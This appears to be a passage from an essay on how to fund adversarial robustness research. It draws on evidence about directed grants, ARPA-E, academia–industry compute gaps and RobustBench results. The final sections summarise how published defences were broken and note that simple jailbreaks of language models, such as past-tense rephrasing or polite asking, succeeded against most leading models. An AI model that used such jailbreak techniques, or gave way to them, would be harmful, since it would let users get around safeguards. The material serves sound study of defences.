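After the agreement, yearly public-sector research using Cre-lox was 47% higher than the comparison predicted. The growth came from papers with keywords that were new to research on these mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), a later and fuller account, also found that openness drew in new researchers and did not reduce the creation of new kinds of mice. Critics of open access might have expected a reduction, because weaker patents lower the reward for inventing a tool.

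The main weakness is that all the Cre-lox data trace back to 28 articles, so a few unusually popular mice could strongly influence the results. A new keyword also shows that a topic is new but not that it is valuable.

Aghion et al. present the results as support for the model in which universities leave scientists free and firms direct them. The timing fits, since company patents on both kinds of mice rose quickly and then fell away, while academic papers kept coming for years. But companies have less reason to publish than universities do, so counting papers will always make academic research look more persistent. The agreement with DuPont also gave academics a better tool without changing who chose their projects. The results are therefore good evidence that free researchers branch into more lines of work when they get access to something new, but much weaker evidence about whether a manager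 could have got more from them by directing them to one disease.

For adversarial robustness, the equivalent of the mice would be trained models, attack code and the internal details of commercial systems. Making these openly available should bring in more people and more varied ideas, which would help if the field is short of ideas, but it would not by itself get anyone to do repetitive testing.

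### The price of changing direction

A directed programme needs researchers to work towards its goal, and many will have to switch from other topics. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated what it costs to get researchers to switch, using NIH competitions that set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children.

One of two analyses in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years. This is fairly strong evidence that targeted grants can redirect scientists, but only for about as long as many grants last.

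The other analysis used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to infer how much money it would take for them to change topics. If scientists pass up money for a topic far from their own work but apply for a similar sum close to it, the difference shows how much they dislike moving. Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, a common size of change in the data. No common NIH grant is that large. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduced an abstract of an earlier draft, which estimated that a qualitatively small change would require an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding.

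A chart in the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) shows why the estimates are so high. Applicants responded to larger sums, but they responded much more to how closely a topic matched their past work. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

These dollar figures are less certain than the comparison of winners and losers because they depend on a model of how scientists weigh money, effort and competition. They also don't show that targeted research is poor value. The published paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), found that targeted competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

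Scientists have good career reasons to stay on the same topics. Research on the "pivot penalty" finds that work tends to have less impact the further researchers move from their previous topics. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the paper gave too little attention to the benefits of moving and to the possibility that the rewards arrive later.

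The penalty for changing fields starts before researchers have much of a reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty for people who apply to doctoral programmes outside their own discipline. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of it. Applicants who switched discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A programme that recruits from outside a field may therefore need to provide contacts and training as well as money.

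Very large programmes may have longer-lasting effects than single grants. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid American universities and companies to work on military problems during the Second World War. Using records of the inventions it funded, they compared places and technologies that received more support with those that received less. Places with more support became centres of invention in the same technologies, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention overall also shifted towards the fields the office had funded.

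However, the office chose contractors in places that already had strong laboratories, some of which might have pulled ahead without it, and post-war military spending may have sustained the early gains. Patents are also a poor measure of how well the office managed its projects. The study supports the claim that enough money, spent quickly on related problems, can change a research system for decades. It doesn't show how much of that change came from the office's direction of the work and how much from the size of its budget in a national emergency.

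### Programme managers at ARPA-E

The United States Department of Energy funds research through both managed and ordinary programmes, which allows a closer comparison between the two. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), founded in 2009, hires technical experts for short terms and lets them choose projects, work closely with the teams and stop awards early.

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues assembled data on 1,287 young American clean-technology companies for *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (2020). ARPA-E funded 25 of them in 2010. The others included companies that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, and companies funded by the Department of Energy's more conventional renewable energy office.

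From 2011 to 2014, the 25 companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. The comparison adjusted for each company's age, line of business, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. Companies funded by the conventional office had no such advantage, which suggests that a government grant alone was not enough to raise patenting. Rejected applicants had no advantage either, so the difference was probably not due to more inventive companies applying to ARPA-E.

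ARPA-E may still have picked the applicants most likely to patent. Before the awards, 56% of its chosen companies had filed a patent and 56% had raised venture capital, compared with 38% and 18% of the rejected ones. Adjusting for those differences does not account for anything else the programme directors noticed about the applicants. ARPA-E also celebrates patents as a result of its work, and its directors can cut off funding, so companies had a reason to file more patents whether or not they invented more. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar incentive for teachers to concentrate on what their employer measures.

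Commercial success was less clear. The funded companies did better than the rejected applicants at raising money, surviving, and finding a buyer or going public, but the study detected no advantage over other clean-technology companies. With only 25 companies, it could detect only large differences. The plausible range for later venture capital ran from 0.7 to 5.1 times what comparable companies raised. An ARPA-E spokesperson said in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* that the study also left out start-ups that grew from university research the agency had funded.

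*Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) is a larger comparison that covers universities as well as businesses. It found that ARPA-E awards were significantly more likely than similar awards from the rest of the department to yield both a scientific paper and a patent. Their earlier working paper, which used nearly 4,000 awards from 2010 to 2015, put the odds at least five times higher. If 2% of ordinary awards yielded both, fivefold odds would mean that about 9% of ARPA-E awards did. This is some evidence against the worry that practical direction displaces science, though here too the agency's choice of projects could explain part of the gap.

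Directing research achieves little if managers cannot recognise promising work. Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's internal records to compare the projects its directors selected with those that outside reviewers' scores would have selected. The directors tended to prefer proposals that reviewers disagreed about and described as creative. The projects they chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term, but the study doesn't establish that these choices led to more breakthroughs.

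ARPA-E ultimately aims to change how people produce and use energy. The National Academies concluded in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) that nobody could reasonably expect it to have done so in so few years and on its budget. Evaluators could judge the success of a robustness programme with the same structure sooner, at least for image classifiers, because their defences are quick to test.

### Large teams and small teams

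A manager also has to decide whether to put everyone on one project or divide them into several small groups. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each work by what later authors cited alongside it:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Of the papers published after a given paper, nᵢ cite it but none of its references, nⱼ cite both it and at least one of its references, and nₖ cite its references but not the paper. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the score is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4, which suggests that the paper has largely replaced the work it drew on. A negative score suggests that later authors see the paper as an addition to that work.

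Small teams had higher scores on average, and large teams more often developed existing ideas. Differences in topic explained only a small part of the pattern. Much of it appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, which makes it harder to argue that small teams simply attract more original scientists. But people choose their teams, and they may join a large one because an idea already looks promising and needs more work.

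The score is open to dispute. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation*, showed that longer reference lists lower it. When authors cite more papers, they are more likely to cite both a paper and one of its references, which raises nⱼ even if the ideas have not changed. After adjusting for this, they found that the relationship between disruption and team size was very small, and that it shifted from positive to negative only for teams of eight or more. This weakens the case for treating team size as an important cause of disruption.

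Even the original result would not count against a large robustness project. A large team might suit the project if the ideas for a robust classifier already exist and need to be combined, attacked and repaired, which is "developing" work. If the necessary idea is still missing, several small groups would probably be better. We can't tell from the study which of these situations the field is in.

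### Compute budgets and working defences

Some of the costs in these studies should be lower in machine learning. A biologist who changes topic may need different animals, instruments and permits, but a researcher who moves from making image classifiers more accurate to making them more robust can often use the same chips, software and data. Myers's $4 million is therefore probably too high for such a move. The harm to the researcher's career may be just as great, because being able to reuse equipment doesn't help someone get a job in a field whose reviewers prefer other work.

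Evidence from machine learning itself fits this picture. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examined scientists' careers during the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Scientists who stayed close to their earlier work published more throughout the period. After 2013, though, their papers had less impact than those of scientists who moved further away, and the gap grew over the following decade. Most scientists still moved only moderately. The benefit of moving came when much of the field was heading in the same direction, so a researcher who leaves a popular topic to re-test old defences may not see the same benefit.

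Life-science grants are also a poor guide to the cost of research on leading AI models. An award on the scale of HHMI's would fund a lot of work on small image classifiers but only a tiny fraction of the training of a leading language model. A patient funder and freedom in choosing research cannot make up for that difference, so academics who want to work on such models need a company's cooperation or a much larger shared budget. The mouse study suggests that access to the models could help them a great deal even without new grants.

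Citations are an especially bad measure of success in robustness research. Researchers who break a published defence cite it, so a defence can become highly cited because it failed. Patents are similarly unreliable because a company can patent a method that a skilled attacker would easily defeat. A funder that copied HHMI or ARPA-E and judged the results by citations and patents could see both double without any classifier becoming harder to fool.

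Ordinary grants produced more papers for the money than Pioneer awards, but the number of papers matters less if the aim is to solve a problem. One defence that holds is worth more than ten that fail, and other people can copy it. A funder with a single goal should therefore care more about its best result than about its average. That favours programmes that produce more major successes, even if they also produce more failures.

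Nintil recommends that funders build random assignment into their decisions. Robustness research would be a practical place to try it. A funder could draw lots among applicants of similar quality, give some long grants with full freedom, and put the others in a directed programme with the same money and compute. After several years, the same outside attackers could test the best defences from each group to compare their robust accuracy.

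## Counts of compute, staff and models in universities and companies

A trial like that would need chips, engineers to run them and researchers who stay for several years, and a full directed programme would need more of all three. Companies have access to far more chips than universities and pay much higher salaries, though universities still write most of the papers. The gap in chips matters more for work on leading language models than on small image classifiers.

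### Who builds the notable models

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies and universities built five together, universities built one on their own, and other organisations built the remaining two. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

The research group Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand. Models are included for reasons such as an advance in the state of the art, historical importance or many citations. The list is selective, and a large language model from a famous company is much more likely to be included than a classifier that resists attacks slightly better than earlier ones. The list is therefore good evidence of who can build the largest systems, but a poor guide to who does research.

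Universities still publish far more AI papers than companies do. They produced 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' employers are known, and companies produced 11.5%.

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's supply of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. Supply has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The estimate relies on chip makers' revenue and disclosures and does not divide the chips between companies and universities. But the largest cloud companies' data centres drove much of the growth, so the universities' share is probably very small.

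### The compute divide

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took 650 notable models and picked out those in the top quarter for compute among models of the same period. University teams built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams with only company researchers were building around 81%.

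In 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, teams with company authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Around 30% of company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. These figures measure the chips' top speed, not how long teams used them, so the difference in total compute could be larger or smaller.

Finally, they counted words such as "GPU", the usual name for the chips that train models, in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in such words within a topic was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. Rising costs may have pushed academics out of those topics, but companies may also have moved into topics with commercial promise and used their chips there.

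More recent figures show that ordinary research uses more powerful hardware than before, but still on a small scale. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading conferences on language processing. The typical computing power reported in a paper rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure equals the top speed of four A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Of the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs, only 11.7% used nine or more. About half of all papers gave no number, so the true distribution is uncertain. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) notes that a typical academic in a 2024 survey could also use four GPUs at one time.

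The speed of the hardware used in language papers increased nearly fourteenfold in five years. The compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, which would be about a 4,000-fold increase over the same period. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures hardware speed and the second measures total calculation. Still, a university group that updates its chips at a normal pace falls further behind the leading models every year.

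However, in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied papers on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. They found that compute correlated with national funding and citations, but not strongly with whether the research was academic or industrial. One likely reason for the weak link to industry is that companies do not describe their largest projects in papers. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and several leading companies no longer disclose the size of their models. The compute gap between universities and companies therefore looks far smaller in published papers than among leading models. Published papers are the better comparison for robustness work on small classifiers.

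### Engineers and the cost of repeated training

Universities would need specialised staff as well as more chips to close the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a large cluster needs dedicated people to divide a model among many chips and step in when hardware fails. Universities rarely have them, because a doctoral student in machine learning usually works alone or in a small team. A student who spent two years keeping a cluster running would also have little to show a hiring committee.

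Shared university machines can stand idle even when chips are scarce. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a cluster of more than 1,400 GPUs. After its operators introduced a reservation system for one popular type of chip, average use across the cluster rose from about 21% to 31%. This cost far less than buying new chips. Some of the chips were several years old, so part of the remaining idle capacity may have been of little use.

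Even small models need a fair amount of computation for adversarial training. Each step of an attack recalculates how to change the pixels. Training against a ten-step attack needs about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because it takes ten rounds to construct each adversarial example and one to learn from it. A classifier that normally takes a day to train on four GPUs would take about eleven days.

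A university group can wait eleven days for one training run, but it would struggle to build, attack, repair and retrain a defence dozens of times. A programme with 400 GPUs could do 100 such runs at once and finish about nine a day. How much the extra speed would help depends on whether the key ideas already exist.

### Who leaves universities, and for what pay

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. They matched the researchers' papers to records that employers file for unemployment insurance, so they could still track people who had stopped publishing. The share working in industry, defined as all employers outside higher education (including hospitals), rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

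Young researchers account for much of the movement. The share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left academia each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017 the growth came from moves to firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, while moves to younger or smaller employers stayed level. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

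Such losses add up over a long project. If 6.6% of a university team left every year, about a third would be gone after six years, compared with about a quarter at the 2010 rate. Most of those who left would be the people who write the code and run the experiments.

The pay gap between industry and academia has grown much wider among the best-paid researchers. The top 1% in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while the top 1% in academia earned $301,000 and $392,000. The industry figures are probably too low because they leave out stock options that employees had not yet exercised. The average academic salary fell by 22% after inflation, partly because the field had taken on more doctoral students and part-time teachers.

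Comparing people who left for industry with people who moved between universities gives a fairer estimate of what an ordinary researcher gives up by staying in academia. In AI, the leavers' earnings rose by 63% more, so an academic who turned down such a move accepted about 39% less. For scientists in all fields the premium was 23%, equivalent to accepting about 19% less, which is close to what Scott Stern found among biologists. The larger gap in AI probably reflects how much companies can earn from the work, and a directed programme at a university or non-profit would have to compete with that higher pay.

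Academics published much less after moving to industry. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers of the same age and field who moved in the same year, some to industry and some to another university. Three years later, those in industry were writing about 65% fewer papers than expected from the comparison and obtaining about six times as many patents. Because few academics had any patents, the chance of obtaining at least one in a year rose by only six percentage points, while the chance of publishing at least one paper fell by 30 points.

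The two groups had followed similar paths before they moved, which makes the comparison fairly persuasive. But someone who already planned to publish less would be more likely to choose a company, so the move may not have caused the whole decline. The data also end before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

A successful paper can lead to a job offer. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. They estimate that such moves reduce the number of published papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and 2,000 a year in other areas of computer science.

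A thousand papers is a small loss in a field that produced about 258,000 in 2024, but unusually able people would have written them. Fewer papers do not necessarily mean less research, since a company may put its results straight into its products. In robustness research, however, secrecy also keeps outsiders from testing a company's defences with adaptive attacks.

### Does industry narrow the field?

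Economists and computer scientists have also studied whether companies change which topics the field pursues. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, sorted AI papers by topic and found that research involving companies covered a narrower range than academic research and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and compute. Jurowetzki and co-authors, cited by Akcigit and colleagues, found that scholars who moved to industry produced less novel work.

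*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared academic and company papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be in the most-cited tenth five years later. Company teams also produced 25 leading models in 2022, compared with two from academic teams. Academic papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways, and on the study's main measure of this novelty, the typical academic paper of 2020 scored 2.8 times as high as the typical company paper. Papers by mixed teams were cited often but were no more novel than those by company teams.

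These findings can both be true because the studies measured different things. Klinger and co-authors looked at how widely a whole body of papers is spread across topics, while Liang and colleagues looked at the references within each paper. If a company published 100 papers on language models, each borrowing from a different distant science, the references would look highly unusual but the range of topics would be very narrow. Similarly, companies and universities could complement each other while the field as a whole became narrower, if academics increasingly built on the companies' models.

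Some evidence suggests that academics follow companies' lead in research. Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. A free model expands the research academics can afford to do, much as open access to engineered mice did for biologists. It also gives the company that releases it some influence over what they study.

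None of these measures captures the kind of work that robustness may need most. A careful test of an old defence uses familiar methods and cites familiar papers, so it would score poorly on novelty even if it was useful. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that companies care about small improvements in well-explored areas, whereas academics look for new insights, which are rarer there. If so, companies might be more willing than universities to do the repetitive part of robustness research if it improved a product.

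### What public computing schemes offer

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers access to computers. The largest American scheme for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. It began as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. GovExec (2026) reported that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026 and was becoming a permanent part of the NSF's AI research infrastructure.

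In September 2026 NSF created a centre to operate the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on an award of $35 million over five years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects. The new centre will coordinate the suppliers of computers, run a single website for applicants and train users, which should help with the shortage of engineering skills. But the award, an average of $7 million a year, is for staff and services. It does not cover research or the purchase of infrastructure, according to GrantExec's listing of the original call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

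NAIRR set no formal limit on what a project could request, according to a 2024 copy of NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But applicants must justify every hour, and the committee that matches projects to machines can reduce the amount. The scheme provides computing time but not salaries, so a team needs another grant first. Applicants learn the result within three months and then wait one to three weeks for access, according to a presentation by NAIRR Pilot (2025).

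The NAIRR Pilot's time limits suit short projects. Researchers must use their allocation within 12 months, and reviewers consider the "potential for near-term progress" (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). A smaller start-up allocation lasts up to three months. Someone planning five years of work on robust classifiers would have to keep applying, with no assurance of access to computers after the first year. In Manso's model, this kind of short commitment discourages exploration.

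The supply of computers is also modest. The federal machines that Dahan and colleagues list include 1,360 H100s and closely related chips, which many projects share. The pilot's private partners had offered more, but Amazon, Google and one of Nvidia's cloud services were "on pause" in January 2026. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, put the pilot's early machines at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. That is 0.03% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. AI projects could use these machines for about 3.3 million hours.

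The Department of Energy offers time on larger machines. A project in its yearly competition could request up to 2 million node-hours on the supercomputer Frontier, a tenth of the total available, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*. A node-hour is one hour's use of one node, which on Frontier has four accelerator chips. The table converts these amounts into the number of chips running continuously for a year. The chips differ in speed, so the figures show only the rough scale.

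| Source of compute | Chips running for a year |
|---|---|
| A typical academic in the 2024 survey | 4 |
| All AI projects in NAIRR's early allocation | About 380, if each hour is for one chip |
| The largest request allowed on Frontier | About 910 |
| All H100-class chips on NAIRR's federal machines | 1,360, shared among many projects |
| A company training a leading model | More than 100,000, though usually for months |

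Public schemes can therefore give a university team a hundred times its usual compute, but not enough to train a leading language model. Frontier's limit would be ample for a large programme on image classifiers. The team would need the skills to use Frontier, though, because its chips come from AMD and much machine learning software was written for Nvidia's.

The way a scheme shares out its machines can also favour small jobs. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) tells researchers without a formal allocation that short jobs using a few processors will generally start much sooner than jobs using hundreds. This scheduling keeps the machines busy and helps many people, but it rewards the small projects that universities already do.

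### Where extra capacity would go

NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals, *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, included reducing models' vulnerability to adversarial attacks among its research aims. By January 2026 the scheme's priorities had widened to scientific discovery, laboratory automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and training, with "security and trust" as part of one item. A robustness project would now compete with projects in medical imaging and materials science for the same chips. The totals for teams and hours do not show how much of NAIRR's compute has gone to robustness.

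Besiroglu and colleagues recommend directing public compute to work that companies are likely to neglect, including safety, security and robustness. Akcigit and colleagues similarly suggest that universities are well placed to do long-term research on robustness. Neither recommendation follows from the data, because the first study measured who uses large amounts of compute, and the second measured where researchers work and how much they publish. A researcher with more chips might test defences, but might equally train a larger model and write a paper that gets more citations.

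University groups can train small image classifiers, so a lack of compute is at most a partial explanation for the slow progress on them. A company with 100,000 chips could use 1% of them to run a robustness programme larger than any allowed on Frontier, but whether it does depends on what its managers expect to gain.

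## What the robustness literature has produced

Extra chips and staff help only if researchers know how to use them. Published results on robust image classifiers give some evidence of whether they do, because researchers have tested these classifiers in much the same way since 2020 and anyone can compare the scores.

### Scores on the standard image test

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten things, such as a cat, a ship or a truck. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and can change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, the usual limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard run by university researchers, ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy under this threat model. Its maintainers test each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A fixed set is less thorough than an adaptive attack,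 so they exclude kinds of defence that tend to make it fail, such as those that behave randomly. They also lower a score if an outsider finds a better attack.

The leading entries mostly use adversarial training. In its modern form, it looks for the weights θ that give

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no pixel changed by more than 8/255

J is again the model's error, and δ is the attacker's change. The program approximates the inner maximum with an attack of about ten steps, pulling back any pixel that moves too far, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

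The table gives some of the leading scores from Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the leaderboard's documentation.

| Year | Robust accuracy | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 54.92% | Trained the classifier on other images first |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Added unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Used a larger model and extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | Varied the training images more |
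| 2023 | 70.69% | Added artificial images from a better generator |
| 2024 | 73.71% | Balanced model size against data and used more compute |

Scores rose by about 11 points in 2019 and 2020 and by about 8 in the following four years. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recalled that the trend up to 2020 had looked like a straight line that would reach about 90% within a few years. Much of the improvement came from extra training images. In the 2020 work, the same model design scored 57.14% without extra photographs and 65.87% with them.

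In mid-2026 the 2024 score was still the highest on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranked the same model first, and *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counted 98 models for this threat model, none published after 2024. The lack of newer entries may reflect declining interest as well as a lack of success, because many researchers had moved on to language models.

A classifier with high robust accuracy can still do badly outside the threat model. In an example from the leaderboard's documentation, an ordinary classifier correctly classified 74.4% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained ones correctly classified only 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, but attackers can pick the kind that works best. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds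 of attack at 20 strengths. When the testers counted only the worst result, the models did worse than random guessing.

### What more compute buys

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated whether progress on CIFAR-10 had slowed for lack of scale. The team, four researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, produced the current top entry. They trained models with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images, then fitted a formula to the results:

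L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the error after training, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The team estimated the other quantities from the data. The first two terms shrink as the model and the image collection grow, but E does not. B and E depend on how realistic the artificial images are. The formula predicted the error fairly well for two image collections that the team had not used to fit it.

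According to these estimates, the number of weights and the number of images should grow at about the same rate, so a team with ten times the compute should use roughly three times as many of each. Earlier researchers had made their models too large. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute as the previous record holder to train a model with 79 million weights. It scored 71.59%, about one point more than the older model, which had 267 million. A larger training run then reached 73.71%.

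However, the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited perfect images, a model would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations in training to match people, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to 3,000 years of work for 25,000 leading chips. They report that their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations, so compute would have to grow nearly a billionfold. If compute for robustness doubled every five months, as it has for notable AI models, that would take more than twelve years. These figures extend the formula far beyond its data and apply to adversarial training with one family of models. A better method could need much less compute.

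The study used fairly little compute. Its hundreds of training runs took more than 10²² operations in total. By the team's conversion, 10²² operations would take one leading chip about nine months at full speed. Programs rarely reach full speed, but a university group with a few such chips could probably manage a study of this size.

Part of the remaining gap comes from flawed test images. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best model, and on average they gave the original label to about 64% of them. If people would also get right every image the model did, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, close to the formula's ceiling. In many of the rest, the attack had erased the original object or drawn a different one. The team judged 727 images invalid for reasons like these. Without them, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate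 to 96.46%.

The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, all of them authors. They also favour people, because the attack was designed to fool the model and nobody tried to fool the human viewers. But the invalid images show that a perfect score on CIFAR-10 is impossible under the usual rules. Some altered pictures no longer fit their original label, so the goal of giving them that label is slightly less clear than it first appears.

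*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger language models are not consistently more robust. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) describes experiments on models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models sorted text into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email, and the attacker could add a string of characters to the end of the text. On the spam task, the attack's success rate fell from about 90% on the smallest models to 10% on the largest, but the trend was weak or absent on some other tasks.

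Adversarial training gave steadier results. When the team doubled the compute used for it, an attacker also needed about twice as much compute to succeed equally often. But the defender uses far more compute to begin with. If a defender needs 1,000 units of compute to make an attack require one unit, making it require two takes another 1,000. The largest AI companies may have enough compute to do this, and Gleave encouraged them to try, but said the necessary experiments were beyond a non-profit like FAR.AI. The training also protected smaller models much less when the attacker put the string in the middle of the text instead of at the end.

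### Why published defences keep failing

RobustBench became necessary because many researchers had reported scores that were far too high. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attackers later broke more than 50 defences from leading machine learning venues, often using standard methods that already existed when the defences appeared.

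Many of these defences hid the classifier's mistakes without removing them. If a defence adds a random step, or one that blocks the calculation of how each pixel affects the error, the attack fails and measured accuracy rises, but the harmful inputs still exist. An attacker who knows about the defence can find them by averaging over many random runs or by replacing the blocking step with a smooth approximation.

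Simple checks can reveal a faulty robustness test. An attack with more computing time should do at least as well as one with less. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, since they can replace a cat with a dog, so the test is wrong if the classifier still appears robust.

Talluri's review describes several cases in which later tests found defences weaker than first reported. Researchers broke seven defences from a single conference in 2018. Two years later, the team that built AutoAttack re-tested more than 50 models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. In 2025 another team defeated defences that use an image generator to clean up each picture before classifying it. Earlier testers had calculated the direction of attack incorrectly and tried too few random runs. AutoAttack can also overestimate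 robustness, and a later attack beat it on 16 of 20 models. Talluri is one independent author summarising other people's work, but this history agrees with specialists' accounts.

Automated attacks on language models are weaker than those on image models, so good results against them are less convincing evidence that a defence works. An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but has to change text by at least a word or word fragment. Automated attacks often fail even against models with no special defence, while people still manage to jailbreak them. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which putting a forbidden request in the past tense, or asking politely, was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time. Talluri cites a case in which an automated attack succeeded against a defended model only 2% of the time because the attack was weak. When researchers changed only the attack's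 objective, its success rate rose to 50%.

### One success against every possible attack

An attacker needs only one input that the model misclassifies, while a defender has to rule out all of them. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each can move up or down by as much as 8, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of the picture, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

There are too many permitted changes to an input to check one at a time. A program can sometimes prove that none of them will alter the classifier's answer, which is called certification. But finding the worst change exactly is NP-hard for most practical models, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Most certification methods either fail to scale to large datasets or add a great deal of computation. Certification also guarantees much less robustness than attacks appear to show, and the true level lies between the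 two.

The same asymmetry affects what researchers publish. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang classified 644 of them as mainly about attacks and 518 as mainly about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 in security venues and 1.12 in AI venues.

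Zhang argues that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and attackers without making the model slower or less useful. Each new language model is also a new target, which attackers can write another paper about. A university laboratory can often demonstrate a weakness in a model, but in Zhang's words "making it robust can become an industrial systems problem", which is close to the argument for a directed programme.

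The counts only partly support that argument. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading general machine learning conferences, the cited papers included slightly more defences than attacks, whereas one computer vision conference had 4.64 attacks per defence and another had 17. General conferences therefore seem willing to accept new defences. The defence in Carlini's one-character break came from a leading security conference, so reviewers do not always apply a high standard for defences, even where one exists in principle. There may instead be a shortage of defences that people have tested properly and then improved.

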